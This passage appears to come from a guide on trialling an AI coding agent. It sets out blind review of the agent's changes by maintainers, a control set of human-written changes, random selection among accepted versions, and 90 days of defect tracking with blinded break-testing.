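Maintainers then assess the final changes without knowing how the agent produced them, so someone first has to remove the agent's description, the AI reviewer's comments and any other clues. Two people should assess each change separately and record whether they would merge it as it stands, what they would want changed and how many minutes they spent.

The set should also include some older changes that human developers wrote and the team merged. If the assessors reject a quarter of those, a similar rejection rate for the agent's changes is less alarming than it looks.

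A blind assessment can't measure how much time the loop saves in normal use, because reviewers would normally see the AI's comments. The team also has to time some ordinary reviews with and without those comments.

#### Follow-up after the merge

Only one version of each change can enter the main code. When the assessors accept more than one, the team should pick among the accepted versions at random, because choosing the one that looks best would hide differences in later defects. The team's normal safeguards apply to every version.

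For the next 90 days, the team records reverts, bug fixes and incidents, and traces each back to the change that caused it. It should also pick a random sample of merged changes from each group and have someone try to break them, because reverts and bug fixes miss faults that nobody has noticed. That person shouldn't know which group a change came from, or they may search harder in one than the other.

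One hundred tasks will probably produce too few serious defects to support a firm conclusion, so the team should keep recording serious defects after the trial ends.
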